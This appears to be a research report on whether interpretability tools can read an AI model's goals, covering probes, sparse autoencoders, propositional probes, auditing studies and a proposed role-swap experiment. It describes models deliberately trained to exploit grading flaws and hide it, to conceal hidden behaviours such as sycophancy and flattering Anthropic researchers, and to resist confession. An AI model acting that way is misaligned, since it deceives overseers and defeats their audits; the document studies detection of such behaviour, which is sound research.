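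To train a probe for "there is a black disc on this square", researchers need some boards where this is true and others where it is false. To train a similar probe for a goal, they would need models they already knew had the goal, but whether a model has the goal is what the audit is supposed to find out.

Even belief is hard to identify from a network's representations. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) distinguish it from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. A probe for truth could respond identically to both states. Telling them apart requires changing the evidence or the stakes and observing how behavior changes, because belief should follow the evidence while acceptance varies with the stakes.

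Friedman and Duede conclude that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has desires. This seems right if access means a snapshot of activations, but less convincing if it includes running the model on any input and tracing what each state does, since that already covers much of the model's behaviour.

An auditor can ascribe goals to a machine without deciding whether it has a mind. Chalmers proposes *generalized* attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. For example, a thermostat might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70, and both facts help predict what it will do.

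### Thought logging

Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a *thought logging* system, which would take the computational facts about an AI system and list its attitudes over time. His example log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the running example might contain "Goal: the agent obeys the operator", then "Judgment, 90%: the operator wants this file deleted", then "Goal: I delete this file."

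He examines four existing methods, and none of them can produce such a log.

| Method | What it recovers | Main obstacle for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Which activations matter for a given fact | Covers one fact at a time, chosen in advance, and has been a method for belief or knowledge |
| Probes | Whether a chosen proposition is true in a small world | Need labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | Active features, with no list fixed in advance | Do not show how concepts combine or what attitude the model has |
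| Chain of thought | Whole propositions, sometimes including goals, in the model's words | Often inaccurate and incomplete |

Causal tracing damages the activations for a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restores them piece by piece to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". Researchers have used the results to edit a model so that it placed the tower in Rome and advised tourists to fly there. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". The edit changed how the model responded to one form of words without changing a fact it could use in both directions.

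Autoencoders are better suited to finding something unexpected. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this feature may mark a trait of the model rather than a concept it is using. The feature could still help an auditor, but it would not show whom the model wanted to please or why.

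### Goals in activations and goals in weights

In Chalmers's terms, the attitudes active in a network's activations are *occurrent* and those dormant in its weights are *dispositional*. A goal that a model always has might remain dormant in its weights most of the time. It might also never take the form of a proposition.

A very small network shows how. Let $x_o$ be the operator's order and $x_a$ the agent's own preference, with 1 for deleting a file and −1 for keeping it. The network's action is

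$$y = w_o x_o + w_a x_a$$

With weights of (1, 0), the agent always does what the operator orders, and with (0, 1), it always does what it prefers. "The agent obeys the operator" is a good description of the first network, but none of that network's activations represents the agent, the operator or obeying. When the order and the preference agree, the two networks have the same activations. The goal exists only as a pattern in the network's behavior, and the only way to find it inside the network is to understand the weights, of which there are two here and billions in a large model.

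Large models can do much more than copy an order, so they may form an explicit representation of a goal when they need one, but it might not be in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts about objects in several boxes. Probes on Llama 3.1 70B did not detect the contents of all the boxes in the vector at the last token. A model could leave such information spread over earlier tokens and retrieve only what a question requires. It might likewise assemble the relevant part of a standing goal in each situation, so no single vector would contain the whole goal. This is only an analogy, because the contents of the boxes came from the text.

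### From parts of sentences to parts of goals

The same limitation applies to the role-filler experiments, which decoded only text that researchers had supplied and nothing that the model wanted. To get from readable sentences to readable goals, an auditor needs five claims:

1. The model's vectors for sentences have parts that a reader can recover.
2. The model represents propositions that no text has stated to it in the same way.
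3. Its goals are among these propositions.
4. The representation of a goal makes the model pursue it.
5. A reader can tell a goal from a proposition that the model only believes or supposes.

The evidence is strongest for sentences. Besides the TPR fits, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found a simple code for relations in two models with about 8 billion parameters each (*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, 2026). The models read short passages. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The vector for each city encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, both counted in order of mention. When plotted on two axes, the city vectors formed a grid. Moving a city's vector across the grid changed the model's answers in the expected way, while disturbing the vectors in random directions had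 little effect.

A code like this could distinguish the role-swapped goals, because the cell for "whom the first party obeys" would contain the operator in one case and the agent in the other. But "the first party" is defined only within a passage. The parties to a goal learned over millions of training examples have no order of mention, so an auditor who had learned to read the grid would not know where to look for the goal.

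Networks can represent some things that their training data doesn't state. The Othello network learned only from lists of moves, yet it represented the board. When researchers changed what its activations encoded about a square, it made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence of an unstated belief-like state that guides action. It is weaker evidence for a shared code, because the board probes identified the contents of individual squares and did not test for reusable roles.

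Studies of agents come a little closer to goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes. Their probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the target, as well as some of its planned moves. The prompt had told the model to reach the target. Decoding the target's location does not by itself show that the model wants to go there.

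Arghal and colleagues also built mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of its runs. It may have acquired an unintended bias toward keys. An auditor would want to discover a tendency like this, but a probe trained to find the target would not have revealed it.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that goals take propositional form. The two-weight network shows that they need not. If a model stores its goals the way Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network stored its beliefs, there may be no separate representation of each goal to read. However, Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams on *function vectors*, which a model forms from a few examples of a task and which make it perform that task. Williams argues that these vectors have some, but not all, of the features of intentions. They show that a vector can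 direct what a model does as well as record what it has read, although the tasks again came from the prompt.

Testing the claim about causes requires an experiment that nobody appears to have done. Edits to GPT-OSS-20b changed how it answered questions about a sentence. The experiment would make a similar edit to a goal instilled by training, swapping the two parties in the goal and leaving the rest of the model alone. To support the claim, the model would then have to start pursuing the reversed goal. If it did so in new situations, that would support the claims about form, cause and attitude together, because a belief with the same content should not make the model pursue that goal.

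### Whether there is one right reading

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a problem from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that several incompatible interpretations of a speaker can fit all the evidence. If the same holds for AI agents, there may be no unique list of beliefs and desires to recover, and the contents of a thought log will depend on its designer's choices.

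A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent receives an order that may or may not come from its operator. Let $p$ be its confidence that the order is genuine, $u$ the value it places on obeying a genuine order, and $c$ the cost of carrying it out. It obeys when

$$p\,u > c$$

Varying the cost reveals the point at which the agent stops obeying, say 0.9. An agent with $p = 0.9$ and $u = 1$ would stop there, but so would a more doubtful agent that cares twice as much about obedience, with $p = 0.45$ and $u = 2$.

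Even showing the agent conclusive proof that the order is genuine doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. Suppose the agent then obeys up to a cost of 1. The first interpretation explains this by raising $p$ to 1, but the second can explain it by raising $p$ to only 0.5, which means the agent remains unconvinced by conclusive proof. To rule this out, the interpreter has to assume that the agent responds rationally to evidence. According to the abstract, interpreters must therefore either justify strict constraints of this kind or give up the idea that attitudes are whatever best makes sense of an agent.

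Chalmers can reply that he never restricted himself to behaviour. His project is closer to that of David Lewis, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. If some quantity inside the agent rose with the evidence and affected many different decisions, that would be a reason to think the quantity was the agent's confidence. The abstract already covers this reply, because it includes internal organisation among the constraints that may fail to determine which interpretation is correct. More evidence rules out some interpretations, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one.

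Another reply uses a view that Chalmers has since developed, which *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes at length. On this view, a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can sensibly be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires are defined the same way. This avoids the question of whether the beliefs are real but does little about underdetermination, because two interpretations could fit the behaviour equally well unless the rules for choosing between them are strict.

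An auditor can settle some differences between goals much more easily than others. As soon as agent and operator disagree, an agent that follows the operator's orders will act differently from one that tries to make the operator follow its own, so the same evidence is unlikely to fit both of these role-swapped goals. It is much harder to tell a desire to obey from a desire for a high score, because the two may lead to different behaviour only when the agent thinks nobody is grading it.

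### Propositional probes

The tool that comes closest to reading whole propositions from activations is the *propositional probe*, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tested on a model with 13 billion parameters. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, which makes six propositions. The method works as follows:

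1. Four linear probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the method compares its vector with the vector for each name, using only 50 directions that carry information about binding.
3. It pairs the item with the best-matching name and returns a proposition such as "Greg works as a nurse".

The comparison works because the model adds matching tags to the vectors of things that belong together. In simplified notation,

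$$z_{\text{Greg}} = f_{\text{Greg}} + b_1, \qquad z_{\text{nurse}} = f_{\text{nurse}} + b_1'$$

where each $f$ identifies the item and the two tags $b_1$ and $b_1'$ match.

After training on simple template sentences, the method recovered all six propositions from 97% of the template texts in the test, 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations. It usually got most of the propositions right, with an average overlap between the returned and correct propositions of 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish, where 1 is a perfect match.

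The probes were most useful when the model's answers were unreliable. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" preceded the template texts, questioning the model recovered all six propositions 7% of the time, while the probes did so 98% of the time. Feng and his colleagues also trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Questioning recovered nothing there, but the probes achieved an overlap of 0.68.

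The activations had therefore preserved much of what the text said even when the model answered falsely. But an auditor would most want to know that the second model gives false answers in Spanish. A list of correct facts about Greg does not include this, although comparing the list with the model's answers would expose it.

These are complete relational statements, but the method could not tell the role-swapped goals apart. It infers the relation from the type of item, so a country implies "lives in". The agent and the operator are the same type of item, and the binding score $d$ is symmetric:

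$$d(\text{agent}, \text{operator}) = d(\text{operator}, \text{agent})$$

The method could show that the two parties belong together but not which one obeys. Feng and colleagues leave role-filler binding to future work.

### Recovering objectives that training put there

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it without knowing this objective. Three of the teams found it. But investigators can work out a description of a model's goal from many clues, so their success does not show that the model contained a goal with the same structure as the description.

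*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise repeatable by providing 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. These included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. A tool that generated varied texts for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspected or altered activations helped with some models, but they made the investigator slightly worse on average on the models with the strongest training against confession.

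One behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. For one version of the model, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder returned topics such as AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked the model about AI policy until its bias became clear, so the relational statement that the model opposes AI regulation came from the conversation.

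Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, while behaving normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used activations helped to find this. A different tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, which produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

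The behaviour most like the running example was deferring to users even when they were wrong. The investigator found it in 17 of 64 attempts through conversation alone and in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of automated test conversations, which are also evidence from behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe work by Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after extra training. Their method identified the subject area of the training much better than questioning the model did. But the two role-swapped goals have the same subject area, so identifying it would not distinguish them.

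### A role-swap test

The following test is this report's own suggestion, and nobody appears to have run it. It would directly measure whether a reader can tell who should obey whom in a goal that a model learned in training.

1. Take 20 copies of a model and toss a coin for each. If it lands heads, reward the copy for following the operator's orders whenever the two disagree. If it lands tails, reward it for getting the operator to follow its own. Use the same situations and vocabulary for both, and never state the goal in words.
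2. Have one team check that each copy pursues its goal in new situations.
3. Give each copy to a different reader, who receives its weights and its activations on a fixed set of neutral texts but never sees its output. The reader names one of the two goals.

If the readers learn nothing from the internals, each has an even chance of being right. The probability that at least 15 of the 20 are right is then

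$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.02$$

For at least 14 it is about 0.06, so 15 is the lowest score with a probability below 5%.

Using separate readers prevents a single lucky guess from giving 20 correct answers. Someone who saw all 20 copies might notice that they fell into two groups, and would then only have to guess which group had which goal.

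Five or fewer correct answers would also be informative, because that result is as unlikely by chance as 15 or more. It would suggest that the readers could detect the difference but had reversed the role labels.

A score in between would be weak evidence that the goals were unreadable, because 20 models are not many:

| Readers' true accuracy | Chance of at least 15 correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
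| 75% | 62% |
| 90% | 99% |

The readers' preparation matters as much as their score. If they practised on other copies with the same two goals, they could learn to recognise traces of each kind of training without reading anything part by part. They should instead develop their method on ordinary sentences about clerks and managers and apply it unchanged. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found another risk by studying language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Training such a reader on the activations of a model that was hiding a concept could make it worse at reporting that concept.

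If readers trained on ordinary sentences could also read a system's goals, that would be the first direct evidence that what researchers have learned about sentences carries over to goals. It would not prove that the goal has separate parts, since a reader might be responding to the whole pattern. Swapping the two parties inside the vector would be a stronger test of whether the goal has separate parts.

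It also would not prove that the reader had identified an attitude. To test for this, researchers could train half the copies to know which party obeys the other in a simulated office without pursuing that arrangement. Readers would then choose among four answers, and random guessing would get 10 or more out of 20 correct with a probability of about 0.01.

The test would be easier than a real audit, because the readers would know the possible answers in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. If the readers failed this easier test despite good accuracy on ordinary sentences, auditors would have little reason to trust the method on a goal that nobody had planted.
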